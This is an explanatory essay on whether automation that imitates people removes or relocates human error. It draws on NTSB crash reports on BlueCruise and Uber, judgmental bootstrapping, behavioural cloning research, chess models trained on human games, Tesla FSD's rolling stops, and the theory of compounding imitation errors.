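# Whether human-imitating automation removes or relocates human error

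## What it means to remove an error or to move it

Automating a task means transferring it from a person to a machine. People have automated much of flying, driving and running chemical plants, and more recently some office work, partly in the hope that machines would make fewer mistakes. When a machine takes over a task, people no longer make mistakes doing it. But people usually still design, monitor and repair the machine, and take over from it, and they can make mistakes in any of those jobs. Human error may therefore decrease, or it may move to those jobs. A machine that learned its task by copying people may also have copied their mistakes.

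On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, switched on. On certain mapped highways, BlueCruise steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching the road. At 74.7 mph, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) and found no sign that either the Ford or its driver had braked or steered.

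The driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at that speed, and a driver ahead of him had swerved around it. But he was following directions on the central screen to a charging station, and he spent at most about one of the last five seconds looking at the road. Ford had fitted a camera on the steering column to guard against such inattention. It triggered an alert whenever the driver looked away for more than five seconds at a stretch, and had done so twice in the last half minute. But any forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer, so in the final five seconds the system rated him attentive.

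The car failed to slow down partly because of a design decision by Ford's engineers. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not respond to a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. The engineers chose this limit because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and braking needlessly on a highway endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention the limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was on but did not activate. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect sensors of that generation to detect a vehicle with enough confidence to trigger braking in such conditions.

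The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It listed the system's inability to respond as a contributing factor. This is a fair reading of one crash, but it doesn't show whether BlueCruise increases or reduces harm on the roads, since people driving unaided also hit stopped cars.

### Three kinds of system

The speed control that failed to slow the Ford is engineered automation, meaning a system that does a task people used to do and is built from physics and control theory rather than from human examples. The classic case is an aircraft autopilot, which holds an altitude by measuring the difference between the aircraft's height and the height the pilot selected, then moving the control surfaces to correct it. Its designers worked out how far to move them from the way the aircraft responds, without needing to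 study how a pilot's hands move.

Engineers have two ways of building human-imitating automation. They can interview experienced operators, write down the rules those operators give (if the temperature is high and still rising, cut the fuel a little) and program a controller to follow them. They can also record what people do and train a system to imitate it. In behavioural cloning, the simplest version of this second method, the system trains on many recorded situations, each paired with the action a person took, until it produces the same actions itself.

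These systems go wrong for different reasons. An autopilot fails when a sensor gives a false reading or the aircraft meets conditions its designers left out. Its limits are often written in a specification, like Ford's 65 mph. A controller written from operators' rules is limited by what the operators could put into words, and skilled people do a good deal that they cannot describe. A system trained on recordings can pick up those undescribed habits, including the bad ones. Its limits are harder to find because nobody wrote down its behaviour.

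The error rate of an autopilot is a poor guide to the error rate of a system that copies human drivers. Findings about the person watching the machine probably transfer better, because monitoring a machine that rarely fails is much the same problem whatever is inside it. But a human check helps most when the machine fails where people don't. A machine that copies people may fail where they do, for example on a cyclist half hidden by glare, and then the person watching is likely to miss the cyclist too. Evidence from cockpits and control rooms mostly concerns engineered automation, so it needs adjusting for these shared failures before anyone applies it to a machine that copies people.

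Real products also mix the kinds. A car may recognise pedestrians with software trained on pictures that people labelled, and then brake according to a rule that an engineer wrote.

### Where an error can sit

A human error is something a person does, or fails to do, that falls short of what the task required and makes harm more likely. Errors can be random, varying from one occasion to the next, or systematic, recurring in the same direction. A driver who wants a two-second gap to the car in front makes random errors by leaving one and a half seconds today and two and a half tomorrow, and a systematic error by leaving one second every time.

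If a person's judgements are off by *b* on average, and scatter around that average with variance *s*², their mean squared error is *b*² + *s*². Averaging over many judgements shrinks *s*² but leaves *b* unchanged. So a system fitted to thousands of a person's decisions can be more consistent than the person, but may keep their bias.

Automation of any kind tends to make error more systematic, because every copy of the software behaves alike. Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E with the same version of BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph, killing the drivers of both. The two Mach-Es failed in the same way, even though their drivers had made rather different errors. The Mach-E driver in Philadelphia had been drinking and was probably using a phone.

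An error can occur in performing a task or in supervising an automated system that performs it. Failing to brake for a stopped car is an error in the task, whether a person or a computer controls the brake. A supervisor watches the system and must correct or replace it when it goes wrong. Supervisors can fail through complacency, which means checking a machine less than its actual failure rate warrants, or through automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary.

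A handover passes control from the machine to a person, and either can initiate it. It creates new chances for error, because the person may react late, misread the situation or overcorrect. Design errors are made long before a handover, and Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, counted them as potentially a major source of operating problems. Mechanics can also introduce errors during maintenance, for example by refitting a camera slightly out of line.

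One accident can involve several of these. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. When it registered that a collision was imminent, it was designed not to brake in an emergency but to rely on the operator in the driver's seat, who had been looking at her phone. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and the NTSB faulted the company for doing too little about complacency among its operators. Two careful people could disagree about how many errors this accident involved, but they would more easily agree on the harm.

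### The SAE driving levels

Automated systems differ in how much supervision they require from a person. For cars, the engineering body SAE International has defined six levels of automation, which it publishes jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The table condenses the definitions in their *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021).

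| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout, ready to act at once |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving, under set conditions | Need not supervise, but must take over on request |
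| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving, under set conditions, and can bring itself to a safe stop | Can be a passenger, or absent |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The same, wherever a person could drive | Can be a passenger, or absent |

BlueCruise is a Level 2 (partial automation) system. Automatic emergency braking does not count towards any level, because it acts only for a moment.

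Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 changes the person's job from supervising the system to being ready to take over on request. A Level 3 system that reaches its limits issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. A Level 4 system must be able to handle the situation without a person's help. In one example from the ISO and SAE taxonomy, a car with a fault switches on its hazard lights, pulls on to the shoulder, parks and summons help. This ability makes driverless operation possible, with no person in the vehicle responsible for watching or taking over. Waymo's cars are the familiar example, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses them to explain the levels. People still have to check the cars before they go out, assist them remotely and repair them.

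The levels describe the role a design gives to the person, whether or not the person fills it. A driver who ignores the road at Level 2 is still, by definition, the driver. The levels do not rank designs by safety. They apply to whichever feature is on at the time, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the highway and Level 0 on a side street.

### Counting total harm

Suppose a machine does a million tasks of some kind, such as a million car trips, with a supervisor watching. The total harm, T, is roughly

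T = a(1 − c) + h·f + v

where

- a is the number of errors the machine makes without announcing them, each of which would do harm if nobody stepped in;
- c is the share of those errors that the supervisor catches in time;
- h is the number of handovers the machine requests;
- f is the chance that one of those handovers ends badly;
- v is the number of times the supervisor does harm by intervening when the machine was doing fine.

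H is the harm people do when they perform the same million tasks unaided. Automation removes error on balance if T is less than H. Design and maintenance errors have no separate terms because they do harm through the other terms. For example, Ford's 65 mph rule increased a, and the timer that a 0.2-second glance could reset lowered c.

As an invented example, suppose that H is 100. The machine makes 20 unannounced errors, of which the supervisor catches half, and requests 500 handovers, of which one in a hundred ends badly. Two of the supervisor's interventions do harm. T is then 10 + 5 + 2 = 17, far below H.

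In that example, automation has both removed and relocated human error. An investigator who read the files on the 17 accidents would find that ten got past a supervisor, five followed a handover, and two began with a supervisor who should have left the machine alone. The investigator could look for a supervisor's lapse or misjudgement in every file, and could reasonably report that automation had moved human error into supervision. Someone who compared 17 with 100 could just as reasonably report that automation had removed most of it. Much of the argument about automation is between people who look at the remaining accidents and people who look at how far the total has fallen.

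If the machine instead makes 150 unannounced errors, and the handovers and interventions stay the same, it is worse at the task than an unaided person. The pair still does far better than a person alone if the supervisor catches 90% of the errors, which makes T 22. If the supervisor catches only 30%, T is 112 and the pair does worse than a person alone. The pair matches a person alone when the catch rate, c, is 38%, so with a mediocre machine the result depends almost entirely on c.

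When the machine is good, adding a supervisor is justified only if the supervisor prevents more harms than they introduce. A supervisor prevents a·c harms and introduces h·f + v, which are ten and seven in the first example. If c fell below 0.35, the machine would do better alone, provided it could deal safely with the 500 situations in which it now asks for help. Designers of Level 4 cars may face this trade-off, because the ISO and SAE taxonomy allows them to prevent an occupant from taking over to reduce the risk of a crash.

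The formula treats a and c as independent, but they are probably linked, because people are bad at spotting things that rarely happen. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people briefly viewed driving scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. The experiment involved no automation, so this figure can't be used directly for c, but it suggests that supervisors may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. In the invented example, suppose engineers reduce the machine's errors from 150 to 20, while the supervisor, with less to catch, goes from catching 90% of them to catching 25%. Fifteen errors get through both before and after the improvement, so T stays at 22.

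Measuring T and H is harder than defining them. The harms need weighting by severity, because a death should count for more than a dented bumper. H also has to come from the same kind of task as T. Hands-free BlueCruise works only on selected highways with dedicated entrance and exit ramps, so comparing it with people driving on all roads would be of little use. Even the count of accidents can be incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum.

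## The view that copying people removes their errors

People rarely do the same task in exactly the same way twice. A pilot holding an altitude sometimes lets the aircraft sink while reading a chart, and a lender may refuse an application on Friday that they would have approved on Monday. A machine that copies what people usually do in each situation leaves out these lapses, so it may do the task better than the people it copied. This is the best argument that human-imitating automation removes error, and the oldest evidence for it comes from psychologists' studies of predictions made on paper.

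### Replacing a judge with a formula

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and concluded that the formulas did better. Researchers had fitted those formulas to real outcomes, such as students' later grades, so the formulas didn't imitate anybody. Around 1970 Lewis Goldberg, Robyn Dawes and others asked whether a formula would still predict better than the expert if it were fitted only to the expert's predictions. Replacing a judge with a statistical model of that judge's past judgments is called judgmental bootstrapping.

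A judge reads a set of files, each containing the same few numerical measures (the cues), and makes a prediction about each one. A researcher then finds the weights on the cues that best reproduce the judge's predictions and uses the weighted sum in place of the judge. The researcher uses the actual outcomes only at the end, to check whether the judge or the formula came closer to them.

A formula fitted to a person's judgments usually predicts better than the person does. Dawes collected the early results in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Goldberg had asked 29 clinical psychologists to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality questionnaire, and models of the psychologists' judgments beat 26 of them. When graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, every one of them did worse than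 his or her own model.

Dawes knew of one published study in which people outperformed the models built to imitate them. Robert Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and their models 72%. But the result depended on how the data were prepared. When Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios in the same data, 72% of the models outperformed their officers.

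### The lens model equation

Psychologists use an identity called the lens model equation to work out where the gain comes from:

r = G·Rs·Re + C·√(1 − Rs²)·√(1 − Re²)

where

- r is achievement, the correlation between the judge's predictions and what actually happened;
- Re is the predictability of the task, meaning how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome;
- Rs is the judge's consistency, meaning how closely the judge's predictions follow a weighted sum of the cues;
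- G is the match between those two weighted sums, and is high when the judge gives each cue about the importance it deserves;
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, and is positive when the judge knows something useful that the formula misses.

Suppose G is 0.7, Rs is 0.75, Re is 0.8 and C is zero. The judge's achievement, r, is 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.42. A model of the judge applies the same weights every time, so its Rs is 1 and its achievement is G·Re = 0.56. Replacing the judge with the model raises achievement by G·Re − r = 0.14.

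The best possible formula for this task would score 0.8. The model scores 0.24 lower because it weights the cues as the judge did, and the judge weighted them wrongly. Bootstrapping removes random error but keeps systematic error like this. It also keeps systematic error that the equation doesn't measure. If a judge predicts every student's grade half a point too high, the model copies that error, but neither the judge's nor the model's correlation with the actual grades changes.

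The model also loses C's contribution. If C were 0.35 in this example, the second term would add about 0.14 to the judge's score and the gain would vanish. Carelessness can lower Rs, but so can an expert's skill in combining cues in a complicated but sensible way, because the resulting judgments also depart from a weighted sum. The formula treats that skill as noise.

### How much the formula gains

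Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered lens model statistics from 78 papers covering 259 task settings and almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' average achievement was 0.55, and the models' was 0.64. These correlations account for about 30% and 41% of the variation in outcomes, so the improvement is useful. But they calculated the models' scores as G·Re, and noted that only trials on fresh cases can really test such a model.

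The gain also depended on the judges' expertise, averaging 0.11 for novices and 0.01 for experts. C was 0.17 in the expert settings and 0.03 in the novice ones, so the experts probably knew things that a weighted sum of the listed cues left out. The gain was smaller in field studies (0.06) than in laboratories (0.10), where experimenters often design the task so that the cues are all there is to know.

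Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) used stricter inclusion criteria in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*. They included 35 studies covering 52 realistic tasks, and excluded any study in which the judges got feedback or a chance to learn. The average gain was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). Correcting for measurement error and similar problems, which they could do for 44 of the tasks, raised it to 0.23. The gain was larger for novices before the correction but larger for experts after it, so it is unclear how much experts stand to gain.

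Kaufmann and Wittmann count ten tasks in which the model failed to beat the judges, though their task-by-task results show it behind in 11 and level in six. It did worst in a study of estimating IQ from responses to inkblots, where it scored 0.14 to 0.19 below both clinicians and students, but in another study of the same task it scored 0.05 above the clinicians. It also did worse than managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed, and polygraph examiners judging who was lying. In four weather-forecasting tasks it brought no improvement.

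Dawes also found a result that casts doubt on the idea that the formula distils the judge's expertise. He and Bernard Corrigan built thousands of formulas with random weights, keeping only the direction of each cue (better test scores always counted in a student's favour). They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome in five studies.

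| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

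Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better every time. All the formulas are perfectly consistent, so the table supports the idea that inconsistency makes people less accurate. But it also suggests that the judges were mainly useful for knowing which cues to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Copying how they weighed the cues added little, and in several cases probably reduced accuracy.

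Making a person's judgments more consistent doesn't help when the weighing behind them is worthless, as one medical case shows. Three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored nine features of each, and then rated how severe the disease was. According to Dawes, the ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, while a formula fitted to survival times predicted them from the same nine scores. For what appears to be the same set of biopsies, Kaufmann and Wittmann report that models of the pathologists did no better than the pathologists.

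### Copying skilled control

Unlike predicting grades, which is a one-off judgment, flying is a stream of small actions, each of which changes the situation the pilot faces next. In the 1990s Donald Michie, Claude Sammut and others tried behavioural cloning on tasks of this sort, mostly in simulators. They started with pole balancing, in which a person pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright on it. There they noticed that the clone sometimes performed better than the person, and they called this the clean-up effect.

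In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) applied the method to a simulated Cessna. Bain and Sammut (2001) report in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* that three people each flew the same route 30 times, from take-off through two turns to a landing. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged the action with the state of the aircraft a moment earlier, to allow for human reaction time. This produced about 90,000 records.

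The researchers then used the program C4.5 to turn the records into decision trees, one for each control in each stage of the flight. To build a tree for the elevator, which pitches the nose up or down, the program starts with all the elevator records in one group. It tries questions about the aircraft's state, such as whether the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon, and keeps the one that best separates records with different actions. It splits each resulting group the same way until most records in a group show the same action. One pilot's take-off tree had two questions. The autopilot left the elevator level if the nose was above 4 degrees, and pulled back hard if the nose was lower and the aircraft was moving.

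If nothing stopped it, the program would keep splitting the records until it had accounted for the pilot's slips too. Suppose that 40 records show the nose low during take-off. In 37 the pilot pulled back, and in the other three the pilot's hand slipped and pushed forward. If the fuel gauge happened to read between 61 and 63 pounds in those three, the program might add a branch that pushes the nose down whenever the reading is in that range. Pruning cuts off branches that rest on too few records or that don't improve accuracy. All 40 records then fall into one group, and the autopilot pulls back, as the pilot did in most of them.

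Bain and Sammut report that the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly, and they thought pruning had removed the effects of the pilots' inconsistency and inattention. That is plausible, but two other things helped. The autopilot averaged each control setting over several recent values, which would smooth any pilot's flying. The researchers also pruned each tree further and further until it could no longer fly the aircraft, and kept the smallest tree that still worked. They therefore chose trees partly by testing them on the task, which gave them information that pure copying does not use.

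Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, went on to clone a person's flying of a simulated F-16 fighter. Their autopilot used a flight plan to switch between 72 separately learned behaviours, and it controlled the aircraft more tightly than the person it had learned from.

In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko reviewed cloning experiments on pole balancing, piloting, crane operation and machining metal with electrical sparks. Researchers had seen the clean-up effect in all of these tasks, but only "occasionally". The method did not guarantee a working clone from a given set of recordings, and clones tended to be brittle when the task changed.

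Bratko also describes a pole-balancing experiment that complicates the idea of a cleaned-up copy. Eight students practised on a simulator, and two who had balanced the pole tried to write their methods as programs. After about a week neither had a working program, partly because some of their decisions were reflexes they were barely aware of. One of them then recorded two careful demonstrations and gave them to a learning program, which produced several successful controllers.

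But Bratko found that one of these clones behaved differently from the student. The student typically kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps before reversing, while the clone reversed at almost every opportunity, about five times as often. Its movements looked more like those of a standard controller derived from the physics of the pole. If the clone had copied the student and removed only the slips, it should have kept the student's rhythm. Bratko attributed the difference to the form of the data. The learning program had used exact numbers for the current state of the cart and pole, while the student probably relied on rougher features, such as which way the pole was leaning, and on what had just happened. When Bratko converted the same recordings to rougher features and added the previous push, the program produced a tree that seemed to capture the student's strategy.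 So a clone can do a task well without doing it the person's way, which makes its behaviour harder to predict from watching the person.

### Chess models that outplay their sources

People now make the same argument about generative models, which produce text or other data by imitating enormous numbers of human examples. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested it on chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. The models got no rules, no picture of the board and no information about the players' skill. One model trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

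The first two models reached ratings of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but only when the researchers lowered a setting called temperature. A model of this kind gives each possible next step a probability, and at a temperature of 1 it chooses in proportion to those probabilities. At a lower temperature, *t*, it in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*t* and rescales the results to add up to one, which makes the most likely option even more likely.

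Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and 15% make each of four different blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time, like the players. At 0.5, the probabilities are squared and rescaled, which raises the best move to 64%. Near zero, the model plays it practically every time, which is equivalent to holding a vote among the players and playing the winning move. A pruned tree similarly takes the pilot's most common action.

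Zhang and colleagues proved that some step of this kind is necessary. If every expert is equally likely to have supplied each example, a perfect imitator scores exactly the average of the experts, which can't exceed the best expert's score. They also proved that voting can beat the best expert in two simple cases: a single expert who is usually right but sometimes acts at random, and a group of experts who are each right about different things and guess at the rest. In the chess experiments, most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. This fits how weaker players lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then blundering at a critical moment.

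The third model never rose above its 1500-rated players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data, because voting helps only when the voters make different mistakes. A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used simulated experts to study which kinds of diversity matter. It distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its sources. In skill denoising, the experts' errors cancel out. In skill selection, the model draws on whichever expert is good at the question. In skill generalization, it combines what different experts know to answer questions that none of them could. The last two add abilities that a single judge or pilot could never have supplied, so a model trained on many people has more ways to beat them than the early clones had. Today's chatbots also go through further training that isn't pure imitation, which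 Zhang and colleagues deliberately set aside.

### Which errors cancel

Voting can also make things worse. If 60% of players in the chess example fall into the same trap and 40% avoid it, the model falls into the trap 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it does so 69% of the time, and near zero, the setting that removed scattered blunders, it always does. Pruning a decision tree has the same effect if the pilot usually does the wrong thing.

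The argument therefore holds only if errors vary randomly between occasions or people, so that the right action is still the most common one in each situation. Copying one person can remove only the errors that vary between occasions. Sammut and colleagues built a separate autopilot for each pilot because pilots fly differently, so a habit that one pilot repeated on every flight would have stayed in the copy. Pooling many people can also cancel habits, provided the habits differ. An interviewer who always favours confident talkers is systematically wrong, but that bias may disappear among a hundred interviewers with different weaknesses, though not if most of them favour confident talkers.

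Human driving contains both scattered and shared errors. Drivers glance at their phones at different moments, so recordings of any particular bend will mostly show people steering round it properly, and a system that copied them could leave out the glances. But a great many drivers follow too closely in heavy traffic every day, and a system that copied the most common behaviour would do this more reliably than they do. How much harm copying could prevent depends on how much each kind of error causes.

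## The view that a copy keeps human errors and adds its own

People who doubt that copying removes error usually start with shared habits. Most drivers, for example, slow down at a stop sign without quite stopping, and a system that learns from recordings of them learns the rolling stop as normal driving. Skeptics add that a copy can make mistakes its human sources wouldn't make, either because it drifts into situations that no recording covers or because it learns to respond to the wrong thing.

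### Rolling stops, programmed and learned

Tesla's cars have rolled through stop signs for two reasons. The first was a rule that engineers wrote. In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" feature to the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its partial automation system. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the driver had enabled the feature, the view was clear, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise it stopped fully. In January 2022, after two meetings with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Tesla announced a recall of 53,822 cars and turned the feature off with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature.

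IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that human errors in coding replace human errors in driving. The recalled feature partly fits that description, since a few engineers made a choice that thousands of drivers used to make for themselves. But the engineers made that choice deliberately, wrote down its limits, and could delete it.

The second reason was learning. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes Musk's demonstration of version 12 of FSD in August 2023. A neural network trained on video from Tesla owners' cars had replaced almost all of version 11's more than 300,000 lines of control code, and no line of code made the car stop at a stop sign. Ashok Elluswamy, who ran the software team, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to stop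 because regulators insisted. Even so, at one stop sign during the demonstration, the car slowed, crossed the painted line and carried on.

If Elluswamy's figure is right, 10,000 recordings of drivers at stop signs contain about 50 full stops, so a system that always took the most common action would rarely, if ever, stop fully. Tesla responded by selecting its examples. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk in which a project member says Tesla used only recordings of people who "handled a situation well". Human graders watched the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

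Selecting examples this way can produce a copy that drives better than the average person, but it can only remove what the graders recognise as bad driving. A passenger might well give five stars to a smooth rolling stop at an empty junction. Human judgment still shapes the result, now through the grading.

It is hard to tell how much of the habit remains. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, includes results from tests in six cities between June and November 2025. FSD handled 2,516 of 2,707 stop signs (92.9%) without the safety driver stepping in, compared with more than 99% of intersections and crosswalks. Tesla gives no causes for the 191 failures, which could include missed signs as well as rolling stops. It classed none as safety-critical.

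In the same document, Tesla asks permission for FSD to keep another common habit, exceeding the detected speed limit when the surrounding traffic is faster. As evidence, it cites a sample of occasions when FSD was over the limit. In 98% of them, the car was going no faster than the median vehicle around it. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, has asked EU governments to reject two of FSD's speed functions, as it explains in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026).

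Some of FSD's speeding doesn't look like imitation of human drivers. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, reports on tests by a Belgian road safety group, Johanna.be. In 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested, FSD averaged 44 km/h. The car also displayed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones, sometimes just after identifying a 30 km/h sign correctly. That points to a fault in tracking the limit, which a human habit of speeding wouldn't explain.

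Drivers can also break a traffic rule without doing harm. A car that rolls through an empty junction at 4 mph, with a clear view in every direction, probably endangers nobody. The programmed feature at least checked for other people first. A learned rolling stop is as safe as the human version only if the network has also learned what drivers check for before they roll. Some of FSD's reported errors are ones few drivers make habitually. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an investigation into cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. NHTSA has not blamed imitation for these errors, but a copy can produce errors of its own in well-understood ways.

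### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a careful driver stays near the middle of the lane. A system trained to copy that driver's recordings gets thousands of examples of driving near the middle and hardly any of driving near the edge. If it steers slightly wrong and ends up near the edge, the lack of examples makes it more likely to steer wrong again.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their result. Take a task of *T* steps, each of which costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations the person meets, the copy chooses a different action from the person with probability ε. Then

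expected cost of the copy ≤ expected cost of the person + ε*T*²

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the copy can cost up to 10 more than the person, out of a possible 100.

The square comes from the worst case, in which a single slip ruins every step after it. The chance that the copy has slipped by step *t* is roughly ε*t*, which is 0.1% at the first step and nearly 10% at the hundredth. It averages about 5% over the whole task, so about five of the 100 steps go badly. The bound of 10 is about twice that number, but both grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length would roughly quadruple the expected damage.

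If the copy could correct each slip immediately, the extra cost would be about ε*T*, or 0.1. Ross and colleagues prove a more general limit of *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If recovering from a slip adds the equivalent of five bad steps, the extra cost is at most 0.5. On a mountain road with no barrier, *u* could be nearly as large as *T*, because even an expert can't recover from driving off the edge.

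In this better bound, however, ε is measured over the situations the copy itself reaches, so the copy has to be accurate in situations its human source never encountered. Ross and colleagues designed a training method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to achieve this. A copy first trains on recordings of a person performing the task. It then performs the task while the person supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it reaches. The researchers add these answers to the original recordings, train a new copy on everything, and repeat. After several rounds, they keep the version that does best in validation.

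The method beat earlier ones at steering in a kart-racing game, with a human player as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. But it requires a lot of work from the expert, who must keep saying what to do in situations they would never have got into. It also doesn't correct shared habits, because a driver who rolls through stop signs will give the rolling stop as the right answer every time.

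Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replied that cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty without any of this extra work. Their result depends on how training scores the copy's mistakes. The simplest score counts how often the copy's action differs from the person's. Their result instead uses the logarithmic loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the copy gave to the action the person took. (With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.) The sum of these losses over a recording measures how likely the copy was to reproduce the whole run, so the training works on complete runs as well as single steps.

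Foster and colleagues show that, with *n* recordings, the limit on the extra cost then grows in proportion to *T*/*n* instead of *T*²/*n*. Three conditions have to hold:

- the expert always does the same thing in the same situation;
- the network is capable of representing the expert's behaviour exactly;
- a single network handles every step, instead of a separate one for each.

Under these conditions, correcting the copy on its own mistakes brings no further improvement in general. In tests of the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with trained programs as the experts, the copies did no worse on longer tasks. Task length also made little difference in cloning text generation, though that result was less clear-cut.

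Human drivers fit the first two conditions poorly. They vary from one occasion to the next, and they react to things a car's cameras may not record, such as a distant siren. Foster and colleagues prove that the quadratic growth is unavoidable in general when experts vary, although it disappears in tasks where mistakes are easy to recover from. They also accept that cloned systems are probably unstable in practice, for reasons that existing theory doesn't capture well.

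The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that the most important factor is whether an error can be corrected. The autopilots that Sammut and colleagues cloned in the 1990s flew entire routes, and some showed the clean-up effect. Their small errors probably had little chance to build up, because a light aircraft in calm air is fairly forgiving, often more so than city traffic.

### Learning the wrong cue

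A copy can also match the recordings almost perfectly for the wrong reason. De Haan and colleagues named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), using the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light reliably shows when the driver is braking, so a system that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. Once the system is driving, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it may fail to brake for a pedestrian, even though the driver in the recordings braked for pedestrians.

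The most common version involves the copy's own previous action, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) is about this "copycat" problem. Suppose a system records a driver's pedals ten times a second, and the driver switches between braking and accelerating once every ten seconds. A copy that repeats the last action will match the driver in 99 of every 100 records, but after braking for a red light, it will keep braking indefinitely when the light turns green. Using the previous action isn't always harmful. Bratko's pole-balancing clone became more faithful to the student when it could use the previous push. But the previous action can predict the person's next one so well that the copy never learns what the person was responding to.

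More recordings of the same kind won't necessarily help, and neither will testing the copy on recordings it hasn't seen. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical pattern as low error on recorded data followed by poor performance once the system acts for itself. To find out whether a copy has this problem, a developer has to let it drive, at least in a simulator.

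Researchers have proposed several remedies. De Haan and colleagues trained a system on many guesses about which features matter, then tested the guesses by letting it act. They had seen the confusion arise in natural settings, but tried the remedy only in simplified ones where they had added the misleading feature themselves. *Fighting Copycat Agents* describes a method that works from recordings alone and targets one misleading feature, the previous action. Pfrommer and colleagues varied the starting conditions to identify misleading features, and tried this on balancing a pole and moving a simulated arm. These experiments show that the problem can sometimes be cured, but in settings much simpler than driving in traffic.

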